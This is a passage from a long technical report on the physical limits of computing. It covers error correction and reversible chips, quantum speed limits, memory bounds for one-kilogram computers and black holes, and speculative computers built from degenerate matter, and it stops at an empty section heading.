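Error correction is a more basic objection because it involves erasure whatever the machine is made of. When heat or radiation flips a bit, the machine must find out which bit has flipped. Nobody could have predicted the result, so the machine can't uncompute its record of the error and must eventually erase it. If each operation goes wrong independently with probability p, the records contain at least

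H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per operation on average. At an error rate of 1%, this is 0.08 bits, so error correction alone would keep the machine from doing more than about 12 times better than one erasure per operation. At one error in a million operations, it is only 0.00002 bits. Reaching these minimums would also require compressing the records before erasing them. A machine that simply wrote down a check bit after every operation and erased it would be back to one erasure per operation.

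Errors therefore set a minimum energy per operation, but that minimum can be far below the Landauer limit if errors are rare. They should be rare in electronic circuits. The charged wire in the example stores about 120,000 kT, so random thermal motion would almost never flip it, and slow switching recovers most of that energy. The objection is more serious for molecular computers that store each bit with only a few kT.

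The cost of hardware is the biggest obstacle in the near term. In 2023, an H100 cost about ten times as much as the electricity it would use in five years. Suppose that a reversible chip had the same price, speed and power consumption, and that slowing it down reduced its energy use as in the table. Replacing one chip with ten that ran at a tenth of the speed would cost an extra $270,000 and save $2,700 in electricity. If h is the price of a chip and e is the cost of its electricity at full speed, then running s times more slowly costs hs + e/s in total for the same work. This is lowest when

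s = √(e/h).

A tenfold slowdown is therefore the cheapest choice only when the electricity would cost 100 times as much as the chip. For that, chips would have to become 1,000 times cheaper relative to electricity than they were in 2023. A hundredfold slowdown would require them to become 100,000 times cheaper. This estimate ignores the cost of cooling and power equipment, which would make slower chips somewhat more attractive. A shortage of electricity could also make them worthwhile sooner.

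None of these objections gives a fixed maximum for operations per joule. They suggest that the maximum depends on leakage, error rates and hardware prices, all of which engineers can reduce. But a forecaster who ignores the Landauer ceiling because of reversible computing is also predicting that devices will become extremely cheap, since otherwise few people would buy enough of them to run them that slowly.

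### How far the hardware has got

Michael Frank built test systems with reversible logic at MIT in the 1990s and later worked on it at Sandia National Laboratories. He is now a senior scientist at Vaire. Much of the published case for reversible chips therefore comes from people with a stake in the company.

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy, according to Frank. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

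Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times, gives more detailed figures. It uses Vaire's "recovery factor", the energy the logic uses divided by the energy it loses as heat in each cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. Ice River reached 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, while simulations had predicted 2. The share of energy recovered is 1 minus the reciprocal of the factor, so these factors correspond to 44%, 29% and 50%. The result for the adding circuit matches the 30% in Science News.

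The press seems to have reported the simulated figure before the measured ones. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that Vaire said initial tests showed its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. He noted that nobody had independently verified this. eeNews Europe reported that the chip's expected performance came from simulation.

It is also unclear how Ice River would compare with a good conventional chip. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the measurements compared it with a standard square-wave driver, which switches the voltage suddenly. That isolates the benefit of slow switching but doesn't count any extra circuitry that reversible logic needs. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized" to concentrate on the resonator. Vaire would aim to make a second chip competitive in performance, power and area. Ice River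 runs at 500 MHz, a sixth of the clock speed of a 3 GHz processor, and Vaire is aiming for 1 GHz.

eeNews Europe reports that Vaire's long-term goal is an AI chip approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of conventional silicon. FirstPrinciples describes 4,000-fold as a theoretical upper estimate and says Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. To get a 4,000-fold gain from recycling alone, a chip would have to recover 99.975% of its energy, compared with the 29% measured for the adding circuit.

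Even a 4,000-fold gain would be too small to test whether the Landauer ceiling can be passed. It would raise the H100's 3 × 10^12 operations per joule at 8-bit precision to about 1.2 × 10^16, which is 2,500 times below the ceiling Forethought calculated for computers that erase information. For the next few generations of chips, the useful comparison is with the energy lost in sudden switching, ½CV², which is much larger than kT ln 2.

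Outside engineers have been encouraging but cautious. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University called the energy recovery exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He said engineers can make up for the chips' lower speed by packing them more closely, because they run cooler, but that this raises the cost.

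No outside laboratory appears to have published measurements of a Vaire chip, and no measured results seem to be public for a 2026 chip. In September 2026, the German technology magazine t3n called Vaire's hardware promising but said that further demonstrators had to follow (*Chips mit recycelter Energie*, 2026).

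## Limits on speed and memory from energy and size

A reversible computer could reuse its energy, so physics sets no fixed minimum on the energy it loses per operation. But the energy it contains still limits how fast it can run, because a system with more energy can change more quickly. Physicists can therefore calculate the most operations per second that a given mass could perform, even if it gave off no heat. Energy and size also limit how many bits a computer can hold.

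### How energy limits speed

A quantum system can be in several energy levels at once, a state called a superposition. Each part of the superposition has a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate equal to the energy of its level divided by Planck's constant, h (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds).

Consider a system in an equal superposition of two levels with energies 0 and 2E, so that its average energy is E. The phase of the lower level stays fixed, while the phase of the upper level completes 2E/h cycles a second, where h is Planck's constant. After half a cycle, the system's state is orthogonal to its original state, which means a measurement can distinguish the two with certainty. If one state represents 0 and the other represents 1, this half cycle is a NOT operation. It takes h/4E seconds, and another half cycle restores the original state.

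No system with average energy E can reach an orthogonal state sooner, as Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. The Margolus–Levitin bound is therefore

changes per second ≤ 4E/h = 2E/πħ,

where E counts only energy above the lowest the system can have. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 changes per second.

The proof tracks the overlap between the original state and the current one, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. The overlap is a complex number, and an inequality for cosines shows that after a time t

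real part ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part.

When the states are orthogonal, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Mandelstam and Tamm showed in 1945 that a system takes at least h/4ΔE to change from one state to a distinct one, where ΔE is the spread (the standard deviation) of its energy. Because the spread can be much larger than the average energy, their bound allowed for a very fast machine with little energy. Margolus and Levitin's later bound rules out such a machine because it depends on the average energy, E. They also found that a system changes state fastest when it flips between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of distinct states makes at most 2E/h changes per second, half the maximum rate for two states.

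For a while some physicists assumed that the minimum time was the longer of the two times h/4E and h/4ΔE. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that this is nearly right. Only an equal superposition of two levels, like the one above, reaches the minimum exactly, and its spread equals its average energy. When the spread and the average differ, some states come arbitrarily close to the minimum without reaching it, so the combined limit can't be tightened using only these two quantities. Levitin has estimated that computers would take 75 to 80 years to reach the speed limit. Chau and Zeng (2023), in *A Unifying Quantum Speed Limit For Time-Independent Hamiltonian Evolution*, derived a single formula that includes several such limits, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that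 reaches the Margolus–Levitin bound exactly.

Hans Bremermann had already proposed a similar energy limit on computing in 1962, based on the least energy needed to communicate a bit. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the energy-time uncertainty relation and overlooking that several states can share one energy level. Sending a bit is also a different task from changing a system's state, so the Margolus–Levitin bound replaced Bremermann's limit rather than correcting its value.

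### A one-kilogram computer

In 2000 Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², the mass is equivalent to 8.99 × 10^16 joules. If all of this energy went into operating logic gates, the computer could perform

2E/πħ = (2 × 8.99 × 10^16) / (3.14 × 1.055 × 10^-34) = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Dividing the same energy among more gates doesn't change the total number of operations per second. With a million gates, each runs a million times slower than a single gate using all the energy.

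Ordinary computers are much slower than the energy bound allows, for two reasons. Nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and they use huge numbers of electrons to represent each bit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10^-16 joules per operation. That much energy would allow 6 × 10^17 changes per second, 200 million times the clock speed of a 3 GHz chip. Some small quantum computers already flip their qubits as fast as the bound allows, but only if the bound is calculated from the tiny energy of each qubit's interaction with its control field.

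The computer's memory depends on how many distinguishable states a kilogram of matter and energy can have in a litre, which physicists can calculate from its maximum entropy. Calculating that entropy exactly would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, so Lloyd estimated it by treating the whole kilogram as light in thermal equilibrium, which would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvins. The entropy of such light is 4E/3T, or 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin for each bit gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other particles would raise the figure only slightly, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would give ten times the memory. With all the memory in use, each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second.

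Lloyd himself points out several obstacles. One is containing the memory, which would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. He compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Another is controlling the plasma. It would look random to an outsider, but the computer would have to keep it in one exactly specified state and guide it from step to step. Designers of quantum computers use low energies because this makes the machines easier to control.

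Errors are a third obstacle. The computer has to get rid of them as heat, and its surface area limits how fast it can radiate that heat. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in 10^10 operations. Even with that few errors, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun, and would need energy supplied at the same rate. It would use up the energy equivalent of its entire mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd takes this as a reason to run such a machine well below its maximum speed.

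Keeping the kilogram as ordinary matter avoids the explosion. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and each could hold one bit. The forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, which is roughly what the Margolus–Levitin bound gives for the energy of one chemical bond. The total of 10^40 operations per second is ten orders of magnitude below the figure for the plasma, while the memory is only six orders of magnitude smaller. Lloyd therefore thinks that engineers may get closer to the limit on memory than to the limit on speed. Moving data in and out would still be slow, since reading 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

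### The Bekenstein bound

The estimate of 10^31 bits depends on what fills the litre. The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981, does not. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 5 centimetres, this is 1.3 × 10^42 bits, about 60 billion times the memory of the plasma. Hot light falls far short of the bound, but a black hole reaches it.

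Adding mass to the region raises the bound until the region collapses into a black hole. Its capacity then depends on its surface area. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a maximum of about 10^69 bits per square metre. A sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres could therefore hold about 3 × 10^67 bits, but only as a black hole with more than five times the mass of the Earth. This limit on memory is 25 orders of magnitude higher if a forecaster fixes only the computer's size and not its mass.

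### Shrinking the computer

Some computations split into parts that many processors can work on at once, while in others each step needs the result of the one before. Light takes about 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the one-litre computer, and in that time each bit of the plasma could flip about 10^10 times. The computer would therefore behave like a vast number of nearly separate machines. If each step had to wait for a signal from the far side, the computer could perform only about 3 billion steps per second, the clock speed of an ordinary processor.

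A smaller computer of the same mass suits serial computation better, but the advantage grows slowly as the computer shrinks. By the formula for hot light, reducing the radius tenfold cuts the memory to about 18%, so each remaining bit flips 5.6 times as often. Signals cross the computer in a tenth of the time, so the number of times each bit flips during a crossing falls by a factor of only 1.8.

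Compressing the computer past the density of an atomic nucleus eventually turns it into a black hole. A one-kilogram computer reaches this point at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. Lloyd calculates that it could then store 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or roughly 5,000 terabytes, and the Bekenstein bound gives the same figure at that radius. The table compares the three forms of the computer.

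| One kilogram as | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Flips per bit while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, about a litre | 10^25 | 10^40 | 300,000 |
| Hot plasma, one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 10^10 |
| Black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 0.2 |

The black hole and the plasma have the same energy, so they have the same total speed. But a signal can travel around the black hole in less time than a bit takes to flip, so every bit can affect every other bit at each step.

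### Could a black hole compute?

A black hole loses mass by giving off Hawking radiation, and a small one evaporates almost at once. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds and perform about 10^32 operations. Reilly and Lloyd's formula gives a lifetime of about 8 × 10^-17 seconds for the same mass. The difference probably comes from how many kinds of particle each calculation lets the hole emit, since a hole that emits more kinds evaporates faster.

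Despite its speed, this computer would not be especially efficient. All its mass would end up as radiation, so 10^32 operations would amount to about 10^15 per joule, compared with Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule for ordinary computers that erase information. A heavier black hole would perform more operations per joule because it would last much longer.

To program the black hole, someone would have to choose the exact state of the matter that forms it, and the answer would have to come out in the Hawking radiation. In classical physics nothing escapes a black hole, and physicists don't yet have a full quantum theory of what happens inside one. Lloyd relied on work in string theory suggesting that the radiation carries out the information in an altered form.

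Even if it does, reading the answer may be impractical. Reilly and Lloyd explain that the first half of the radiation looks completely random. No one could begin to extract the result until about half the hole's lifetime had passed, and doing so would require measuring all the radiation emitted so far and fully knowing the hole's internal dynamics. They cite work suggesting that the hole scrambles information much as encryption does, which would make decoding it extremely hard.

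Errors may be a worse problem. Over its lifetime, the black hole performs far more operations than the number of bits it can hold, and it has to store or get rid of the information each error produces. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a one-kilogram black hole could tolerate at most about one error in 2 × 10^15 operations. They call error correction "physically intractable" even for very small black holes, a more pessimistic view than Lloyd took in 2000.

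### From state changes to useful operations

The Margolus–Levitin bound applies to changes of state, but forecasters are interested in useful operations. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests that physicists might treat energy as exactly the rate at which a system computes. Using that idea in forecasts would require at least that people can program the changes and that each useful operation needs a change to a distinguishable state.

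Lloyd notes that almost any quantum system can run any program if people can control its interactions, but it is unclear whether anyone could control matter at extreme energies. He gives the example of two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator. The collision lasts about 10^-25 seconds, long enough for some 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, but the nuclei change state according to the laws of physics without performing a calculation that anyone has chosen.

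The total of 5.4 × 10^50 also depends on counting the operations of separate gates. Suppose a computer has a million identical gates that flip together. Its average energy is a million times that of one gate, but its energy spread is only a thousand times larger, because independent variations partly cancel. By Levitin and Toffoli's result, the spread here limits how fast the whole computer can reach a distinguishable state, and this limit is a thousand times lower than the one the average energy would give. The gates still perform a million operations per flip, but the whole computer does not pass through a million distinguishable states one after another.

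#### Jordan's construction

Stephen Jordan, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, challenged the second assumption. He accepted the Margolus–Levitin bound but showed that a quantum computer can perform any number of operations while passing through only a few distinguishable states.

In Jordan's computer, a row of qubits acts as a clock, and a single 1 among them marks the current step. Moving the 1 forward one place applies the next gate of the program, and moving it back undoes that gate. Jordan starts the clock in a superposition, with the 1 spread out as a wave over about as many places as the program has steps. The wave then travels along the row.

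If a wave 1,000 places wide moves forward by one place, its new state overlaps almost completely with the old one. The wave has to travel about its own width to reach a clearly distinguishable state. Jordan adds steps that do nothing at each end of the program, so that the whole wave starts before the first gate and finishes after the last. The computer passes through about three distinguishable states in all, whether the program has a thousand gates or a billion.

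The gates run in the right order even though the time at which each one acts is very uncertain, because the uncertainties are all correlated. In Jordan's worked example, the wave spreads a little on the way, and the computer finishes with the right answer at least 88% of the time.

A broad wave has very low energy. For a program of G gates, the computer's average energy is proportional to 1/G², while its clock speed is proportional to 1/G. A program ten times as long therefore runs at a tenth of the clock speed with a hundredth of the energy, so the ratio of speed to energy rises tenfold, and this ratio has no upper limit. A second version keeps the clock speed constant as the energy spread shrinks, but its average energy isn't close to the minimum, so it exceeds only the speed limit based on energy spread.

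#### What the construction assumes

The clock in Jordan's construction can become arbitrarily fast only if the forces between its qubits can grow stronger. Running ever longer programs at ever higher speeds on the same energy would require those forces to grow in proportion to G or G². Jordan left open whether limiting their strength would by itself restore a speed limit.

Jordan also left open whether such a computer could cope with noise and imperfect components. Each step involves interactions among only four qubits, and he showed how to lay the machine out on a flat surface so that these qubits are close together. But the basic design needs a clock qubit for every step. He found a way to use fewer clock qubits, which requires interactions among more qubits at once, and he didn't know how to combine this with the flat layout.

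The design also doesn't show how to build a one-kilogram machine that exceeds 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Jordan counts only the energy of the interactions, while Lloyd counts the mass of the whole computer. A longer program needs more clock qubits and so more mass, but the clock gets no faster if the strength of the forces is fixed. So if E includes mass, the ratio of speed to energy doesn't grow. Lloyd's figure could therefore still be a true limit for some other reason, but it doesn't follow from energy alone.

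#### Later work

In *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, Sinitsyn (2017) noted that Jordan's work and an earlier paper with a similar conclusion both describe circuit-imitating machines rather than complete algorithms, so comparing their energy use with a circuit's could be unfair. For example, it was unclear whether such a machine could correct its errors without using much more energy.

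Most of Sinitsyn's paper presents a simpler example that supports the same basic point. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and counts the 1s. It must then name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count is divided by 2n. An ordinary computer stores the current remainder and has to flip at least one bit whenever a 1 arrives. Sinitsyn's computer rotates a single qubit by 1/(2n) of a full turn for each 1. Remainders of 0 and n leave the qubit pointing in opposite directions, so one measurement at the end can rule out one of them.

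The qubit has to turn only 1/n of the way to a distinguishable state at each step. If n is 100, it can therefore process the string 100 times faster than a computer that uses control fields of the same strength to flip a bit at each step. This is a complete algorithm that beats the supposed limit, although the task is very special. Small errors in the rotations also add up, so a longer string requires more precise control.

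The same assumption matters in research on black holes. Some theories describe a black hole as a quantum circuit that grows more complex with time, and physicists had used Lloyd's bound as the maximum rate of growth. In *Complexity Is Simple!*, Cottrell and Montero (2017) showed that large black holes modelled as a series of gates must use gates that change the state only slightly, which Lloyd's argument doesn't cover. The review *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) reports theoretical examples in which the growth exceeds the bound.

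Other authors have kept the assumption that a computer passes through a sequence of distinguishable states. In *Quantum Frequential Computing*, Woods (2024) studies how the speed of such computers depends on power. For a fixed running time, four times the power allows at most twice as many gates per second if the system that controls the gates behaves classically, but up to four times as many if it uses quantum effects. Reilly and Lloyd still present 2E/πħ as a limit on logical operations per second, and don't cite Jordan.

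#### What remains of the speed limit

The Margolus–Levitin bound still applies to any computer that must be in a distinguishable state after every step, including one that someone can stop at any point to read its bits reliably. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, likewise describes the combined bound as the ultimate limit for changes between orthogonal states.

For other computers, a speed limit needs further assumptions. Jordan suggests a maximum speed for signals and a maximum density of qubits. Two qubits can't interact faster than a signal can pass between them. If atoms about 0.1 nanometres apart each hold one qubit and signals travel at the speed of light, an operation on two neighbours takes at least 3 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram of ordinary matter, with about 10^25 atoms, could then perform at most around 10^43 two-qubit operations per second, however much energy was available.

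This limit is more than seven orders of magnitude below Lloyd's, so a forecaster who expects computers to consist of ordinary atoms should use it even if Jordan is wrong about energy. It is probably still too high, because under Lloyd's formula an operation between two charged particles takes about 215 times as long as light takes to travel between them, which would lower the total to around 10^41. Packing the particles more closely would raise both the limit and this lower total.

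## What degenerate matter would and would not add

A computer much denser than an ordinary solid would need a different state of matter. Degenerate matter, found in white dwarfs and neutron stars, is so dense that its pressure comes mainly from the rule that identical fermions, such as electrons, protons or neutrons, cannot share a state. Calculations for a kilogram of matter show that greater density would shorten delays but would not increase speed or memory, or reduce the energy used per operation. Even the shorter delays would require a small piece of the material to exist outside a star.

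### Degeneracy pressure

In quantum mechanics, a particle in a box behaves as a wave, and only certain wavelengths fit. Each wave can hold two neutrons, one for each direction of spin. Once the longest waves are full, further neutrons have to take shorter ones and move faster. Shrinking the box shortens every wave and speeds up every neutron, which takes energy. The neutrons therefore exert pressure even at absolute zero, when an ordinary gas would exert none.

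In a white dwarf, electrons supply this pressure, while carbon and oxygen nuclei supply most of the mass. Sandberg gives densities of up to 10^9 kilograms per cubic metre, a million times that of water. If the star's mass exceeds about 1.44 times that of the Sun, gravity overcomes the electrons' pressure. In a neutron star, most protons and electrons have merged into neutrons, and a piece the size of a ping-pong ball would weigh more than a billion tonnes, according to Scientific American's *Neutron Stars*. The calculations below use 2.7 × 10^17 kilograms per cubic metre, the density of an atomic nucleus. At that density, the fastest neutrons move at about a third of the speed of light.

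### Where the idea came from

Some proposals for superdense computers don't involve degenerate matter. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), in *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction*, wrote about "superdense computers" built from exotic particles. *Jupiter brain substrate*, a mailing-list post, reports his figures for two imagined materials, in which switching would get faster as density increased. Higgsinium, in which protons would orbit heavy negative particles called Higgsinos, would be 10^18 times as dense as water. Monopolium, made of magnetic monopoles (isolated north or south poles), would be 10^25 times as dense as water.

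Nobody has observed a Higgsino or a magnetic monopole, so neutron stars are not evidence for either material. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec later pictured future minds handling superdense particles but did not present this as a literal prediction.

Sandberg's 1999 study is more cautious and deals mostly with matter that exists. It suggests storing data in cold white-dwarf matter, where the nuclei form a crystal. Carbon-12 nuclei could stand for 0 and carbon-13 nuclei for 1, allowing up to 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre, or about 10^56 bits in a cold white dwarf as heavy as the Sun. Sandberg considers it less obvious that such matter could process information, and offers only one possibility, a grid of nuclei whose spins influence their neighbours.

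Sandberg says the crucial question for nuclear matter is whether it can form stable structures, which he considers uncertain. If it can, he puts the upper bound at 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre. That is about a hundred times too high, because he takes a neutron star's density to be 10^17 grams per cubic centimetre, nearly 400 times the density of a nucleus. At nuclear density, one bit per neutron would give about 10^38 bits per cubic centimetre. The same error probably explains his estimate of 10^60 bits for a whole neutron star, since a star twice as heavy as the Sun contains only about 2 × 10^57 neutrons.

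The boldest claim is for "femtotech", the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's proposal to engineer at the scale of a femtometre (10^-15 metres, about half the width of a proton). According to Centauri Dreams (2014), a blog about interstellar exploration, he claimed that computing with quarks (the constituents of protons and neutrons) and gluons (which hold quarks together) would outperform nanotechnology by a factor of a trillion trillion.

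Simple scaling gives the same factor. A femtometre is a million times smaller than a nanometre, so 10^18 times as many parts would fit into a given volume, and each might run a million times faster. If that is the reasoning, the gain is per unit of volume. Nuclear matter and ordinary matter have similar numbers of particles per kilogram. A kilogram of nuclear matter has about 6 × 10^26 neutrons, and a kilogram of hydrogen has about as many protons.

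Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, took up the idea in *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom* (2011), focusing on stable degenerate matter. He discusses a proposal by Alexander Bolonkin for threads, rods, tubes and nets of degenerate matter that would last at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Futurismic's *Femtotech* quotes the proposal's statement that no such material exists in nature "as far as we know". Goertzel writes that nobody knows whether it is possible to create degenerate matter at normal gravity, and that some of the necessary calculations are too hard for present methods.

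### Speed per kilogram

The energy bound on speed does not depend on density, so compressing a kilogram of matter does not change its maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

The case for faster switching rests on the speed of nuclear reactions. Sandberg puts their characteristic time at 4 × 10^-24 seconds, compared with about 10^-15 seconds for molecules. If every neutron in a kilogram performed one operation in the nuclear time, the total would be 1.5 × 10^50 per second, about a quarter of Lloyd's maximum. The two figures are close because Sandberg's time is Planck's constant divided by the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Applying it to every neutron therefore assumes that each one uses the energy of its entire mass for switching, but compressing matter doesn't make that energy available.

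### Signal delay

A kilogram at nuclear density would be a cube 1.55 micrometres wide. Light would cross it in 5.2 × 10^-15 seconds, about 1/65,000 of the time it takes to cross a 10-centimetre cube. If each step of a program had to wait for a signal from the far side, the small cube could perform 200 trillion steps per second and the large one 3 billion.

This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because light may not be able to carry signals through neutron matter. Sound could, but in an idealised gas of neutrons it would travel at about a fifth of the speed of light, which would reduce the advantage to a factor of roughly 12,000.

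Programs that need little memory can also get the shorter delay without neutron matter. A cube of ordinary matter 1.55 micrometres wide, with one bit per atom, would hold about 4 × 10^10 bits, or 5 gigabytes, and light would cross it as quickly as a cube of neutron matter of the same width. Density helps only programs that must run their steps in sequence and need more than 5 gigabytes within reach at every step.

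Faster parts make the remaining signal delay matter more. Sandberg measures this with a ratio S, the time a signal takes to cross a machine divided by the time of one switching step. For a one-kilogram cube of neutrons switching every 4 × 10^-24 seconds, S would be over a billion. His three imagined giant computers include a diamond sphere larger than the Earth, with S = 4 × 10^10, and Chronos, a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres, with S = 3 × 10^20. Although Chronos is far smaller, its parts would go through many more switching steps while a signal crossed it.

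### Memory

Neutron matter makes a poor memory because nearly all its low-energy states are full. To store a bit in a neutron's spin, a computer must be able to flip the spin. But for most of the neutrons, another neutron already occupies the matching state with the opposite spin. Only neutrons near the highest filled energy have empty states within reach.

The highest filled energy, called the Fermi energy, depends on the number of neutrons per cubic metre, n, and the mass of a neutron, m:

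E_F = (ħ²/2m)(3π²n)^(2/3).

At nuclear density this is 9.4 × 10^-12 joules. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant gives the Fermi temperature, T_F, which is about 7 × 10^11 kelvins. For N neutrons at a much lower temperature T, the entropy is

S ≈ (π²/2)Nk(T/T_F).

At 10^8 kelvins, T/T_F is about 1/7,000. A kilogram then has an entropy of 4.3 × 10^23 k, or 6 × 10^23 bits after dividing by ln 2. That is one bit for every thousand neutrons, and about a sixteenth of the 10^25 bits that ordinary matter could hold at one bit per atom.

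| One kilogram as | Width of cube | Light crosses in | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10 cm | 3.3 × 10^-10 s | 10^25 |
| White-dwarf matter | 1 mm | 3.3 × 10^-12 s | 5 × 10^25 |
| Neutron matter at 10^8 K | 1.55 µm | 5.2 × 10^-15 s | 6 × 10^23 |

The figure for white-dwarf matter uses Sandberg's carbon code. The code works because only the electrons are degenerate, which leaves the nuclei free to form a pattern. But a kilogram of diamond has just as many carbon nuclei and could use the same code, so white-dwarf matter would store the same amount of data per kilogram in less space.

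Compressing neutron matter further would reduce its memory. A thousandfold rise in density raises the Fermi temperature a hundredfold and cuts the number of bits at a given temperature to a hundredth. Heating the matter would increase its memory in proportion to temperature. At 10^10 kelvins, which Sandberg estimates is the highest temperature nuclear bonds can survive, a kilogram would hold 6 × 10^25 bits, about the same as a kilogram of diamond.

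The formula treats the neutrons as a free gas, with no forces between them and no protons or other particles mixed in. It also neglects relativity, which matters slightly for neutrons moving at a third of the speed of light. Nuclear forces would change the result somewhat. Sandberg notes that most of a neutron star is probably superfluid, meaning its neutrons have paired up and flow without friction. Pairing would lower the entropy, perhaps by a lot, because breaking a pair takes energy.

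Neutron matter at 10^8 kelvins would hold about 2 × 10^35 bits per cubic centimetre, 13 orders of magnitude more than ordinary matter, which would help if space were limited. But few forecasts depend on a computer's volume, and many depend on its mass or energy.

The same formula also gives a more realistic speed. The energy bound counts only energy above the system's minimum, and cold neutron matter is already in its lowest energy state even though its neutrons move rapidly. At 10^8 kelvins, its thermal energy is ST/2, or about 3 × 10^8 joules per kilogram, which would allow 1.8 × 10^42 operations per second. That is nearly 200 times the estimate for ordinary matter but more than eight orders of magnitude below Lloyd's maximum. The extra speed comes from the heat, and a designer could increase it only by adding energy.

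### Energy per operation

The Landauer limit depends on temperature, not density. At 10^8 kelvins, erasing a bit releases at least 10^-15 joules of heat, about ten times the energy a modern transistor uses per operation. In principle, an engine could recover most of that heat as work, but the net minimum would depend only on the temperature of the surroundings.

Cooling the neutron matter to 300 kelvins would give it the same minimum as any other computer at room temperature. But the kilogram would then hold only 2 × 10^18 bits, according to the free-gas formula.

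Fast switching also needs a lot of energy, even if the machine recovers it afterward. A switch that takes 4 × 10^-24 seconds must involve more energy than ħ divided by that time, or 2.6 × 10^-11 joules, to keep quantum uncertainty from spoiling it. (Sandberg prints 3.75 × 10^-20 joules, which doesn't follow from his formula.) To lose no more than the Landauer limit at room temperature, the switch would have to recover all but about one part in nine billion of that energy, whereas the adding circuit on Vaire's first reversible chip recovered 29%.

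One possible benefit of stronger bonds is less heat from error correction. *The Quantum World*, a teaching page on nanotechnology, notes that nuclear energies are about a million times those of chemical reactions. A bit stored behind such a large energy barrier would almost never flip by accident, so there would be fewer errors to correct. The saving over electronic circuits would be small, because such errors are already rare in them.

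Energy per operation therefore doesn't clearly improve, and nobody knows how much friction a nuclear switch would have.

### Keeping the matter together

Gravity holds neutron stars together, but it would be far too weak to hold a one-kilogram cube of neutrons together. By the free-gas formula, the cube's neutrons would have a total energy of (3/5)NE_F, or about 3 × 10^15 joules, roughly what an 800-kiloton bomb releases. The cube's gravitational binding energy would be only about 4 × 10^-5 joules, nearly 20 orders of magnitude too little. Nuclear attraction between the neutrons would help, but physicists don't expect it to bind pure neutron matter on its own. Without a container of some unknown kind, the cube would fly apart almost instantly.

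Decay is a slower problem. *Sci-fi myths... "Neutronium"*, a post on a mathematics mailing list, points out that a free neutron lasts 15 minutes on average. It then turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Neutrons survive inside a neutron star because a decaying neutron would have to put its electron into an empty state, and other electrons already fill the states it could enter. A small cube would have no trapped electrons to block the decay.

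If the computer has to be an entire neutron star, signals need about 7 × 10^-5 seconds to cross its 20-kilometre width at the speed of light, some 200,000 times longer than to cross the 10-centimetre cube. The delay would still be shorter than in ordinary matter of the same mass, but most computations don't need a machine with the mass of the Sun.

Adding mass leads to the opposite problem. Chronos has a mass of about 4 × 10^35 kilograms and a radius of 100 kilometres, but a non-rotating body of that mass would become a black hole at a radius of about 600,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rotation to prevent the collapse. By his own formula, this works only if the body's angular momentum, divided by the product of its mass and the speed of light, is more than about 300,000 kilometres. For a body the size of Chronos, that quantity can't exceed 100 kilometres even if its edge moves at the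 speed of light, so the design falls short by a factor of about 3,000.

Proponents' best reply is that another kind of dense matter might hold itself together without a star's gravity. Physicists have proposed that matter containing strange quarks, as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei, could do this. Goertzel lists small pieces of such matter, called strangelets, as a possible route to femtotech, but says that respected theories probably differ on whether large ones would be stable. Quarks are also fermions, however, so even a stable, uniform lump of cold quark matter would have mostly full states and the same shortage of memory as neutron matter.

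### Switches, wires and heat

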